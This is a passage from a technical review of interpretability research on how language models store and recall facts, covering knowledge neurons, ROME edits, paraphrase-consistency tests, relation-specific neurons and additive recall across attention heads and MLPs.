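In this model, the method returned some of the same neurons for pronouns, verbs, cities and planets. *Darkness Visible* also reports that, on an average prompt, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons belonged to a group of 27 that it identifies as routing information. Chance would give 0.18. These results support Niu and colleagues' view better than their own comparison of scores does, at least when the search does not remove neurons common to many facts. The results may not extend to BERT, a question *Darkness Visible* leaves open. The nine neurons that Dai and colleagues list for their three example facts include neither of the two number neurons.

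### Words that merely go with plurals

Niu and colleagues then set the plural neuron to zero and recorded BERT's probabilities for words that can come before a noun. All the plural words became less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. Most of the singular words became more likely. The neuron therefore affects many words besides the two used to find it, so "token pattern" is a poor description if it means a link between particular words.

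But "scattered" also became significantly less likely. It can grammatically come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", although it is more common with plurals because of its meaning. "Any", "all" and "unified" have a similar bias, and their probabilities also changed, though by less. Suppressing the singular neuron had weaker, roughly opposite effects, but "single", "unique" and "sole" did not follow the pattern. Niu and colleagues conclude that only superficial cues, such as how often words occur together, can fully account for what these neurons encode.

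BERT's training could also explain the result. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, and "scattered" is a better guess before a plural noun, regardless of what grammar allows. Even a neuron that detected plural nouns perfectly would therefore be useful for raising the probability of "scattered". The experiment measures which words the neuron promotes, but it does not separate the possible causes of its activation. A better test would compare "scattered riots" with "scattered rioting". If the neuron is active before "riots" but not before "rioting", it tracks the noun's number and promotes "scattered" as a side effect.

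The frequency evidence also concerns only grammar. A fact neuron with the corresponding fault would promote the word most often mentioned with a subject instead of the correct attribute. After "The capital of Australia is", it might promote "Sydney" over "Canberra". The web sentences about Dublin that Dai and colleagues print are slight evidence against this, because the two place names alone did not strongly activate the neurons. A proper test would use facts for which the word most often mentioned with the subject is the wrong answer.

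### Large shifts but few changed answers

Editing the number neurons raised BERT's probability for "this" by 316% and "that" by 208% on average, and lowered it for "these" by 124% and "those" by 158%. A fall can exceed 100% because Niu and colleagues divide each change by the smaller of the probabilities before and after the edit. "That" therefore became about three times as likely, and "those" fell to 39% of its original probability. If these averages apply to the same sentences, the odds of "those" against "that" fell by a factor of about eight.

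Yet the preferred determiner changed in at most 5.2% of cases. BERT's accuracy on the basic set fell from 100% before the edit to 94.8% after it. In three variants with adjectives or irregular nouns, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. Niu and colleagues infer that the neurons concentrate information about number but that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

However, counting changed answers misses edits that weaken an answer without changing it. Suppose BERT gives "those" 50 times the probability of "that". An edit that cuts this ratio eightfold leaves odds of about 6 to 1, so the answer is still "those". But on a logarithmic scale, where separate contributions to the odds add up, the edit has removed just over half of the lead.

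Answers may also rarely change because other neurons serve the same function. Niu and colleagues found weaker effects in LLaMA-2, which they attribute to each neuron being relatively less important in a larger model. Such redundancy is compatible with a neuron storing part of an association, but harder to reconcile with the claim that a handful of neurons store all of it.

For facts, Niu and colleagues rely on *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compared ten ways of changing a model's answers. These included the knowledge-neuron edit of Dai and colleagues and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the whole second weight matrix of an MLP instead of a few neurons. The table shows reliability, the share of edits after which the new answer is the model's top prediction. The ZsRE dataset consists of questions and answers, and CounterFact consists of false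 statements to which the model initially assigns low probability.

| Model and dataset | Knowledge-neuron edit | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, ZsRE | 22.51% | not applicable |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | 47.86% | not applicable |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 11.34% | 99.18% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 1.66% | 99.80% |

In the worst of these results, the knowledge-neuron edit installed the new answer in GPT-J for 1.66% of CounterFact facts but changed about 42% of the answers to unrelated prompts. The edited neurons clearly influenced the model, but editing them rarely produced the intended answer.

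The implementation may explain part of the failure. Yao and colleagues used the default settings of an existing re-implementation on models much larger than BERT. They describe adding scaled word vectors to the neurons' outputs, as Dai and colleagues did, but also doubling the neurons' activations, which would normally strengthen the old answer. The original edit succeeded in 34.4% of cases in BERT. ROME's near-perfect scores show that changes to an MLP can control the answer, so the low figures are evidence against editing a few selected neurons, not against editing MLP weights in general.

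### Edited facts in reverse and in other words

ROME treats an MLP in the middle layers as a key-value memory, with the representation at the subject's last token as the key. It changes the MLP's weights so that this key retrieves a vector that makes the model predict the new attribute.

Niu and colleagues tested whether such an edit carries over to related sentences. Their symmetry test uses the relation between a country and its capital, which can be stated in either direction. After an edit that changes Ottawa's country to Italy, the model should give "Ottawa" a higher probability than "Rome" as the next word after "The capital of Italy is". They ran 234 tests of this kind and 703 in the opposite direction, in which they edited a country's capital and then asked which country the new capital belongs to.

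Each of the 568 synonym tests changes a person's field of work and then checks which occupation the model predicts for them. If Anaxagoras's field is changed to linguistics, the model should rate "linguist" above "philosopher".

| Model | Edited relation | Edit succeeds | Related sentence changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | capital of | 96.37% | 23.71% (symmetry) |
| GPT-2 XL | capital | 99.79% | 25.17% (symmetry) |
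| GPT-2 XL | field of work | 99.82% | 52.35% (synonym) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | capital of | 100% | 33.40% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | capital | 100% | 33.64% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | field of work | 100% | 58.36% (synonym) |

In one example, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for "my toothache". It still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain".

These results are evidence against the broad form of the knowledge neuron thesis, which covers MLPs at any position. They have little bearing on the neurons of Dai and colleagues, because those neurons act at the prediction position, while ROME's edit takes effect at the subject, several layers before the model produces its answer.

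The low symmetry scores also follow from the way ROME works. The edit attaches a new value to the key for "Ottawa". The prompt "The capital of Italy is" produces the key for "Italy", which the edit did not target, so it still leads to "Rome". A model could store each fact as two one-way associations, and an edit would then have to change both. Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, had already listed the one-way effect among ROME's limitations. He also doubted that the knowledge is stored in a single layer, because edits spread over several layers work better.

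Yao and colleagues ran their own test of reversed facts, mostly on family relations. For example, after an edit that changes the father of Nebaioth from Ishmael to Babur, the model should name Nebaioth as Babur's son. When they made the edits with ROME, GPT-J answered 46.42% of these questions correctly. When they instead put the new fact in the prompt, along with examples of how to use such facts, it answered 92.96% correctly. GPT-J can therefore reverse a fact in its prompt, but has difficulty when the fact is only in its weights. This could be because the model stores facts in only one direction, or because the edit merely changes which word follows a particular subject.

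The synonym scores are harder to explain by direction, because the person's name comes first in both sentences. But the test requires the model to infer an occupation from a field of work, which is more than recognising a synonym. The scores are also difficult to interpret on their own, because they were published without the unedited model's preferences. If the model did not reliably predict someone's occupation before the edit, it might already have favoured the new one.

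In a further example, on grammar, Niu and colleagues changed the verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is", and found that sentences about pilots kept their plural verbs. They see this as a sign that the edit did not change any general knowledge of agreement. But by ROME's own standard the result is a success, because an edit to one subject should leave other subjects unchanged.

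Niu and colleagues repeated the activation-patching experiments that had motivated ROME. Those experiments had suggested that MLPs in the middle layers recall a fact at the subject and attention in higher layers copies it to the output. Niu and colleagues found the same division on average over factual prompts, but the MLPs also had a weaker, discernible effect at the later site, where attention copies the fact. For subject-verb agreement the division was less clear, and the MLPs had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, above the attention blocks at around layer 25. This result is more relevant to the prediction position than the failed edits are, and it does not rule out that MLPs there contribute to factual answers.

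### From edited facts to learned facts

Later studies found failures that one-way storage cannot explain. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) examined facts that ROME had successfully edited using a question, and found that the model failed to give about 70% of them when the prompt was the beginning of a statement. For instance, after an edit to the answer for "The date of birth of Martha Neumark is?", the model could fail to give the new date after "Martha Neumark was born on". Both prompts have the same subject, relation and direction.

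*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) uses negation to test model edits. Suppose an edit makes English someone's native language. If the model has absorbed the meaning, it should avoid "English" when the prompt asks for a language that is not the person's native one. The paper compares all four combinations of positive and negated edits and questions, and concludes that most of the apparent success of current editing methods comes from shortcuts rather than the meaning of the edited statement.

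Both studies concern weight editing. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) describes a similar failure in selecting neurons, in a model that processes text and images. The edit was meant to change the fact that the common yellowthroat, a bird, is a New World warbler. The top-scoring neurons for the text responded to spelling, so the edit changed how the model handled word pieces beginning with "War" but didn't change the fact. This is very close to what Niu and colleagues mean by a token pattern. But the example comes from an analysis of failures in a method that otherwise performed well, so it doesn't show how common such neurons are.

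An edited fact may also be a poor model of a learned one. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) measured probabilities above 99% for answers installed by editing and around 60% for answers learned in training. In one example, after ROME replaced "Microsoft" with "Apple", the model gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992. An edit this strong may override the model's usual computation. If so, the edit itself would cause the failure to generalise, and facts learned from thousands of varied sentences could behave differently.

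To settle this, researchers would have to run the symmetry, synonym and negation tests on unedited facts. For example, they could check whether a model that knows Canada's capital can also say which country has Ottawa as its capital, and whether suppressing the same neurons harms both answers. If the model can't answer the reversed question, that would suggest that models normally store facts as one-way associations. If it can, and the same neurons matter for both answers, the low scores of edited facts are due to the editing method.

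### The meaning of "knowledge"

Part of the disagreement is over what "knowledge" means. Dai and colleagues follow a behavioural definition, under which a model knows a fact if it can predict the correct answer. By that definition, a neuron that makes the correct answer more likely helps express knowledge, even if it works through word patterns. They leave open whether a model can use stored facts more generally, for example in reasoning.

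Niu and colleagues set a stricter standard for knowledge. Someone who knows that a dentist treats toothaches should also know that a dentist treats tooth pain, and someone who knows that Ottawa is Canada's capital should know that Canada's capital is Ottawa. They refer to the philosophical idea of substitution *salva veritate*, which means exchanging equivalent expressions without changing whether a sentence is true. In their view, what ROME edits has none of the properties that philosophers since Aristotle have associated with knowledge.

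This requirement is reasonable for a person or a whole model, but demanding for a single component. Earlier layers could recognise that "tooth pain" means the same as "toothache" and give both phrases similar representations before any lookup takes place. A French-English dictionary contains the information that *chien* means "dog", even though a reader who starts from "dog" cannot look it up there and needs a different search.

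The conclusion that MLPs do not store facts follows from the failed edits only if equivalent sentences draw on the same stored association. If the sentences use different neurons, we would expect an edit made for one sentence not to transfer to the others, even if the model stores all its facts in MLPs. But this would also weaken the knowledge neuron thesis, because the few neurons found for one set of phrasings would then be only part of how the model stores the fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, dispute the assumption that a few fixed neurons hold each fact.

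A neuron can also hold both a fact and a token pattern. If a neuron promotes "Dublin" whenever a prompt combines Ireland with the idea of a capital, it responds to a pattern in the text, and that pattern amounts to a fact. The neuron would hold only a token pattern if it responded to the word "capital" but not to "seat of government", or if it still responded when the prompt asked for Ireland's largest airport. Niu and colleagues tested grammar neurons and edits at the subject, so their experiments don't show which kind of neuron Dai and colleagues found in BERT.

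## Whether a fact keeps its neurons when the question changes

If a neuron stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it should contribute to the answer whether the prompt is "The capital of France is", "What is France's capital?" or a longer question that uses the fact as one step. Without this invariance assumption, a search can only identify neurons that matter for a particular prompt, not neurons that store the fact. Dai and colleagues build the assumption into their paraphrase filter, which discards neurons that don't recur across wordings.

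### Neuron activity as a gauge of recall

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) explicitly assumes that a fact keeps its neurons when the question changes, and calls this assumption a cornerstone of its experiments. The experiments use two-step questions such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" To answer, the model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and that Mary Barra chairs General Motors. The researchers first asked for each fact separately, in more than five wordings, and used integrated gradients to find its neurons. They then measured how active those neurons were on the two-step question, and took lower activity as a sign of weaker recall.

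In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the neurons found with simple questions were 8% to 13% less active on two-step questions than on simple ones. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, they were 1% to 17% more active than on simple questions. Suppressing the neurons for both facts in a two-step question made 64% to 92% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 4% to 26% for random neurons. So the neurons found with simple questions also affect answers to two-step ones, which supports some degree of invariance.

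But lower activity doesn't necessarily mean weaker recall. The researchers classified 44% of Mistral-7B's correct answers as shortcuts because the neurons for at least one of the two facts were much less active than on the simple question. If the model can recall the same fact through other neurons, some of these answers were not shortcuts.

### Comparing neurons across paraphrases

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues tested the assumption directly on 27,610 facts from ParaRel. They searched for knowledge neurons separately for each wording of a fact, then computed a consistency score:

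consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

Suppose three wordings give the neuron sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 6}. Two of the six different neurons (1 and 2) appear more than once, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. This measure is lenient. If a neuron had to appear for every wording, only neuron 1 would count and the score would be 0.17.

Chen and colleagues labelled a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. They repeated the test with three search methods, including Dai and colleagues' original method.

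| Model | Inconsistent facts, original method | Inconsistent under all three methods | Average score of the remaining facts, original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 60% | 55% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 84% | 77% | 0.16 |

The last column is as strong as the others as evidence against the invariance assumption. Even for the facts that passed, about four out of five neurons appeared for only one wording.

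Part of the inconsistency may come from the search, because a neuron that scores just above the cut-off for one wording and just below it for another counts as a complete change. The agreement between the three methods doesn't rule this out, because all three are versions of integrated gradients. The results also cover only GPT-type models, whereas Dai and colleagues found neurons in BERT that recurred across most wordings.

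Erasing neurons avoids the cut-off problem because it measures what the neurons do. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording of a fact and scored the effect from 0 to 1. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA-3 8B, erasure scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the fact's other wordings. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. The low consistency scores therefore reflect a real difference in which neurons matter for each wording.

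Erasing the neurons for all wordings at once raised the score on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.40. But it doubled perplexity on ordinary text and lowered the score for leaving unrelated facts intact from 0.90 to 0.50. For these facts, the combined set of neurons was too large to remove without damaging the model more broadly.

### Query localisation

Chen and colleagues propose that neurons belong to a query (one particular wording) rather than to a fact, and that attention selects the neurons that become active for a given query. They call this the query localisation assumption.

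To test the first part, they suppressed or amplified different sets of neurons and measured the change in the answer's probability. For inconsistent facts, a query's own neurons affected the answer much more than the neurons found for its other wordings. The difference was largest for neurons common to all the other wordings, but this was almost guaranteed because inconsistent facts have few or no such neurons. The comparison with the combined neurons of all the other wordings is more informative, because that set is usually larger than the query's own and still had less effect.

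For the second part, Chen and colleagues looked for positions in the prompt that receive a lot of attention from a given head, and called them "knowledge synapses". Suppressing the attention to these positions lowered the activations of the neurons found for that query and the probability of the answer. The activations of neurons found for other wordings, and of random neurons, changed little.

This is weak evidence that attention selects among stored copies of a fact. Any neuron at the prediction position gets its information about the subject through attention, so cutting attention should lower its activation whatever the neuron's role. The neurons for other wordings may have changed little because they were barely active to begin with. The intervention was also broad, since its threshold of 0.3 times the average attention could include positions that receive less attention than average.

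The editing method that Chen and colleagues derive from their proposal ranks neurons by how strongly and how evenly they contribute across wordings:

score = 0.7 × mean attribution − 0.3 × standard deviation

They then edit every neuron that scores above 0.3 times the highest score. The table compares this with the two simpler choices for erasing inconsistent facts from LLaMA-3 8B.

| Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts intact | Rise in perplexity |
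|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Ranked by the new score | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

The method also did better when Chen and colleagues edited 100 facts in sequence. It scored 0.41 on other wordings, compared with 0.08 when they edited the neurons for a single wording, although the results varied widely between runs.

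Chen and colleagues see this success as support for query localisation, but it also counts against the stronger form of the proposal. The new score favours neurons that contribute to every wording. If the neurons of an inconsistent fact belonged only to particular queries, no such neurons would exist, and erasing the top-ranked neurons would affect the other wordings less. Even inconsistent facts therefore seem to have some shared neurons, which a search on one wording at a time misses or ranks below others.

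### Neurons that matter only together

A model might also hold a fact in several places. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, describe sets of neurons in which a model can lose any one and still retrieve the fact, but can't lose them all. They call these neurons "degenerate", after a term in biology for different structures that can perform the same function. Each neuron may also have other roles, so deleting one that seems redundant could damage a different fact.

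The algorithm starts with a fact's knowledge neurons. It suppresses each one alone and keeps those for which this barely lowers the answer's probability. It then suppresses every pair of the neurons it kept and records the pairs for which this lowers the probability a lot. Larger sets could have the same property, but testing every subset of *n* neurons would take up to 2ⁿ runs, so the researchers restricted the search to pairs.

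The earlier example of neuron A and its exact twin shows why testing one neuron at a time misses such pairs. Removing one twin lowers the probability of "France" only from 0.998 to 0.953, but removing both lowers it to 0.5.

The same numbers also show a weakness of the pair test. Each twin adds three points to the score of "France", whether or not the other is active. The second loss looks much larger only because the probability starts near 1, where a change in score barely affects it. Two neurons that each supply half of the evidence can therefore look like two copies of the fact. Measuring the change in log odds would help distinguish these cases.

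In a later test by the same team, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* that suppressing all the pairs for a fact in GPT-2 lowered the answer's probability by only 0.9% on average. They replaced the pairs with groups of any size, formed by clustering strongly connected neurons. Suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. Redundancy should produce this pattern, although suppressing every group also suppresses more neurons.

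The original study also used degenerate neurons to check facts. For English facts in a multilingual version of BERT, the neurons' average score separated true from false statements better than the model's own true-or-false judgments. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.54 for the neurons and 0.36 for the model. But the researchers had found these neurons using other facts of the same relation, so the neurons are unlikely to store single facts.

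Redundancy makes the consistency results harder to interpret. A model with two sets of neurons for the same fact might use one set after "The capital of France is" and the other after "France's capital city is". Searching with each prompt would find a different set, and erasing one set would not change the model's answer to the other prompt. The fact would fail the invariance test even though both sets of MLP neurons stored it.

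### One fact in several task formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) compared six ways of asking for a fact that differ in task as well as wording: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false. They followed 230 facts through 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B.

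If all the tasks draw on one store, a fact that the model can use in one task should be available in every other task that it has learned to do. Let E(*f*, *t*) be the first stage at which the model reliably retrieves fact *f* in task *t*. The prediction is

E(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(first stage at which *f* appears in another task, first stage at which the model can do *t*)

Suppose the model can answer an open question about France's capital at stage 40 and can answer multiple-choice questions from stage 50. It should then pick Paris from a list by stage 50. This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and task that Elhelo and colleagues could test, and for 50.3% in a model with 32 billion parameters.

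These figures probably overstate how separate the stores are. The researchers counted the model as able to do a task once it retrieved 25% of the facts in that task. A model at that level may fail on other facts because it still does the task badly. Some tasks also need less knowledge than others. Even if both tasks used the same store, a weak link between France and Paris might be enough to choose Paris from four options but not to produce the name unaided.

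The direction of the failures fits this explanation. Facts that the model could already use to continue a sentence appeared on time in other tasks in 62% to 94% of cases. For facts that it could already use in the two multiple-choice tasks, the range was only 3% to 42%, excluding the true-or-false task, which the model learned very late. The failures after sentence continuation are better evidence for separate stores, but they are a minority.

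Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parameters behind each combination of fact and task. They trained a mask, which is a list of attention heads and MLP neurons to switch off, to meet four conditions:

- switching the components off removes the answer
- copying their activations into a prompt that has "xx" in place of the subject restores the answer
- neither step affects the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task
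- the mask contains as few components as possible

Each mask was trained on five wordings and tested on two others. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, switching off the components lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on the target and by at most 8% on other tasks and facts. Copying the activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the subject was missing. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

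The masks show that a fact can depend on different components in different tasks, but they don't rule out a shared store. The third condition penalises any component that several tasks need, so training discourages the masks from selecting the components that would make up such a store. A model could look up "Paris" in one place and pass it to the output through components that differ by task. Switching off those components would remove the answer in one task only. Copying their activations would restore it, because the lookup had already happened when the researchers recorded them. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute in ways the masks don't capture.

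Their results for step-by-step reasoning suggest another explanation for the more active neurons in the two-step questions. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the components for one task lowered accuracy on that task by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the components for whichever other task's components mattered most lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. While reasoning, a model may restate the fact in a different format and so use that format's components. Neurons found with simple questions could become more active for the same reason, without any change in how well the model recalls the fact.

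### Query-dependent retrieval or sensitivity to wording

Chen and colleagues' results show that the neurons depend on the wording of the query, which doesn't support query-dependent retrieval over subject enrichment. Query-dependent retrieval concerns the relation, and two paraphrases have the same subject and the same relation. If an MLP combined France with "capital of" to retrieve Paris, the same neurons should be active for both paraphrases, provided that earlier layers had recognised the two wordings as the same relation.

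Sensitivity to wording explains the inconsistent neurons more directly. The model predicts Y after "of" in the ParaRel template "[X] is a member of [Y]" and after "with" in "[X] is affiliated with [Y]". The residual stream at the prediction position starts from that word, so neurons that respond to "of" or "with" can appear for one template and not the other. Such neurons would fit Niu and colleagues' description of token patterns.

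However, wording can't fully explain the differences between tasks, because Elhelo and colleagues' masks worked on new wordings within a task and had little effect on other facts. The last word can't explain the differences in this experiment either, because the prompts for open questions, blanks and true-or-false statements all end in "Answer:". Some components therefore depend on both the fact and the kind of question.

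These components could still fit either account of recall. A mask switches off a neuron at every position in the prompt, so we can't tell from it whether the neuron matters at the subject or at the prediction position. Some of the components are attention heads, which might carry an attribute that the MLPs had already retrieved at the subject. Apart from some two-step control questions, the researchers checked the masks against other subjects with the same relation, not against other relations of the same subject. A mask for France and Paris might contain components that identify France in a particular format, and these would be just as necessary for a question about France's official language.

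The consistency score covers only changes in wording, and the masks add changes in subject. To distinguish retrieving an attribute from recognizing a country, researchers would also have to change the relation while keeping the subject the same.

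## Neurons and MLP outputs that serve a whole relation

A neuron that helps a model answer "Paris" may also help it answer "Dublin" and "Ottawa", because it serves the relation "capital of" in general. Such a neuron would narrow the answer to capital cities without storing any link between France and Paris. Neurons like this would also explain why the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues overlap for facts that share a relation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for such neurons by keeping the relation fixed and changing the subject.

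### Selecting neurons by relation

Liu and colleagues studied the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 on 12 relations with more than 300 facts each. The relations include a company's chief executive, a landmark's country, a person's father and a star's constellation. They turned each fact into a prompt such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing and used the rest, except those the model got wrong, to search for neurons that serve the whole relation.

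To find neurons specific to a relation, Liu and colleagues compare the relation's prompts with four times as many prompts about other relations. For each neuron, they average its output over all the tokens of each prompt, rank the prompts by this average, and compute the average precision. To do this, they find the share of relevant prompts among those ranked so far each time a relevant prompt appears, then average these shares. For example, if a small set contains two prompts about chief executives and they rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A neuron unrelated to the relation would score about 0.2, because one prompt in five is relevant. Liu and colleagues treat the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons as specific to the relation.

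Liu and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than usual. In Llama's MLPs, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and an ungated number, and they count these as two neurons. They also count each entry of the MLP's output vector as a neuron. This gives 835,584 candidates in the 7B model and 1,310,720 in the 13B model, so the 3,000 selected are 0.36% and 0.23% of the total, respectively.

Most of the relation neurons are in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model needs the earlier layers to process words and grammar before it can identify a relation. By contrast, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found neurons for particular entities mostly in the early layers of seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one of these neurons erased recall for its own entity but not for others. This would fit a model that identifies the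 subject first and the relation later. But an average over all tokens doesn't show where in the prompt a neuron is active, so the relation neurons may act at the word "CEO" rather than at the prediction position.

### Switching the neurons off

To test the neurons, Liu and colleagues set their outputs to zero and asked about the 50 facts they had set aside. Accuracy fell markedly for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Accuracy fell to zero only for the countries of landmarks in the 13B model.

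Some relations were far more sensitive to switching off neurons than others. In the 7B model, switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, and the fall for musical instruments was similar. Accuracy on occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 neurons (6% of all candidates) switched off. Liu and colleagues suspect that a relation with few possible answers depends on fewer neurons.

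Average accuracy on the other relations hardly changed until 3,000 to 10,000 neurons were switched off. In one exceptional case, switching off 50,000 neurons for the company headquarters relation brought accuracy on all 12 relations close to zero, possibly because some of those neurons are needed to produce any kind of text.

The effects of switching off neurons also accumulate. Liu and colleagues found 103 questions across the 12 relations that the 7B model answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons switched off but not with the top 3,000 off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of these questions. It could answer the other 78 with either group switched off, but not with both off. Most of the failures concerned athletes' positions (11 of 20 questions) and people's mothers (5 of 7).

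In the published version of the paper, Liu and colleagues conclude that neurons contribute jointly and that no single neuron fully encodes a fact. But the test doesn't show that each neuron encodes a different part of the fact. The answer changes only when another candidate scores higher, so two groups of neurons that do exactly the same thing could produce this result.

Frequent facts may have larger leads. Liu and colleagues counted how many documents in Dolma, a public collection of training text, mention both the subject and the attribute of each fact. Facts that survived the loss of 3,000 neurons were more frequent on average than those that didn't, in all but three relations for the 7B model and two for the 13B model. The difference was statistically significant only for the 13B model (p = 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the 7B model).

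### Shared neurons and interference

In the 7B model, the relations "father" and "mother" share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, while two random selections of that size would share about 11. The two relations have many subjects in common, mostly celebrities, which could explain the overlap, but "occupation" and "position in a sport" share 297 neurons with almost no common subjects. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the entanglement between relations is structural and not an artifact of shared subjects.

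Neuron sharing only roughly predicts what happens when the neurons are switched off. The table shows some of the effects Liu and colleagues describe, each from switching off 3,000 neurons.

| Neurons switched off | Accuracy measured on | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's sport | Position in the sport | large fall | large fall |
| Star's constellation | Landmark's continent | fall | fall |
| Company's chief executive | Company's headquarters | slight rise | slight rise |
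| Landmark's country | Landmark's continent | rise | fall |

The effect can run in only one direction. Switching off the neurons for an athlete's position had no comparable effect on naming the sport, perhaps because the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position.

Liu and colleagues call the improvements "interference". In the 7B model, switching off the neurons for another relation raised accuracy on people's mothers in 5 of 11 cases. One possible reason is that the neurons for one relation promote words that compete with the answers to another. If neurons for chief executives promote people's names, for example, removing them would make it easier to name a city. However, each relation has only 50 test questions, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by two percentage points. With 132 pairs of relations per model, some small improvements should occur by chance.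 The rise and fall for continents in the last row also make it hard to treat interference as a stable property of a pair of relations.

### What the selected neurons may respond to

The test facts have new subjects, so the neurons can't be tied to particular companies or stars. They could still respond to something else that a relation's prompts share. Most relations have only one or two English templates, and a neuron that detects the word "CEO" would separate the prompts about chief executives from the rest almost perfectly. Answers can also recur within a relation. For example, a relation whose answers are continents has only seven possible answers.

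There is some evidence that these neurons do more than detect particular words. Liu and colleagues translated the test prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, then switched off the neurons they had found in English. Accuracy fell for most relations in nearly all of these languages. There were exceptions. For example, without its neurons for landmarks' countries, the 13B model failed completely in English but not in German.

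It is harder to rule out that the neurons respond to the type of subject rather than the relation. Only one of the 12 relations is about stars, so a neuron that responds to the name of any star would be mistaken for a constellation neuron. When Liu and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to a type of subject, such as companies or landmarks, they found large overlaps with the neurons for some relations about that type, although most neurons belonged to only one of the two groups. The model may also be able to work out some constellations from the star's name instead of recalling them. In the paper's example, the star is "50 Persei E" and the answer is "Perseus".

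The neurons selected also depend on which value the researchers measure. When Liu and colleagues chose 3,000 neurons by their gate values alone, the results were similar to those of the full search, but when they used only the ungated values, silencing the chosen neurons hardly affected most relations. Setting either value to zero silences the same neuron, so the difference must come from which neurons each measurement selects. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons* reports the same dependence on the value measured. It also finds that the number of relevant neurons varies by relation, which counts against using 3,000 for every relation.

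### MLPs that raise a whole category

Chughtai and colleagues added up the outputs of all MLPs at the prediction position alone in Pythia-2.8B and decoded the sum with direct logit attribution. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the tokens that gained most included the beginnings of Niger, Burkina Faso, Estonia and Zimbabwe. France was not among the top 50. For a prompt about England's capital, Budapest and Oslo came first, and London was not in the top 50 either.

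They then varied the subject within a relation and found that the scores for different sports, countries and capitals changed little. The summed output gives some countries higher scores than others, but these scores are much the same whether the subject is the Eiffel Tower or Machu Picchu.

Even so, the MLPs contributed 30% of the correct answer's final score on average, more than any of the three kinds of attention head. The score is measured relative to the average over the whole vocabulary, so a component that raises every country's score counts as contributing to the correct answer. The percentages also leave out several components that lowered scores.

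To sort the attention heads, Chughtai and colleagues extended direct logit attribution. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so they could split its contribution to the answer's score into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They classified heads as follows:

- **subject heads:** the part from the subject is on average more than ten times the part from the relation
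- **relation heads:** the part from the relation is more than ten times the part from the subject
- **mixed heads:** neither part is that dominant

Subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's score, relation heads 24% and mixed heads 27%. The cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge, and the boundary of the mixed group is fuzzy.

### Adding up partial evidence

Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive if several components each raise the correct answer's score independently, the components favour different sets of words, and their sum favours the correct answer even if no component does so alone. The following scores for the Eiffel Tower prompt are invented to illustrate this.

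| Component (invented scores) | France | Italy | Paris | iron | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Paris |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | France and Italy tie |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | France and Paris tie |
| MLPs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Italy |
| **Sum** | **7** | **5** | **5** | **1** | **France** |

France wins because it is the only word that all four components support. Without the relation heads and the MLPs, Paris would lead France by 5 to 4. Without the subject heads and the mixed heads, Italy would lead by 4 to 3.

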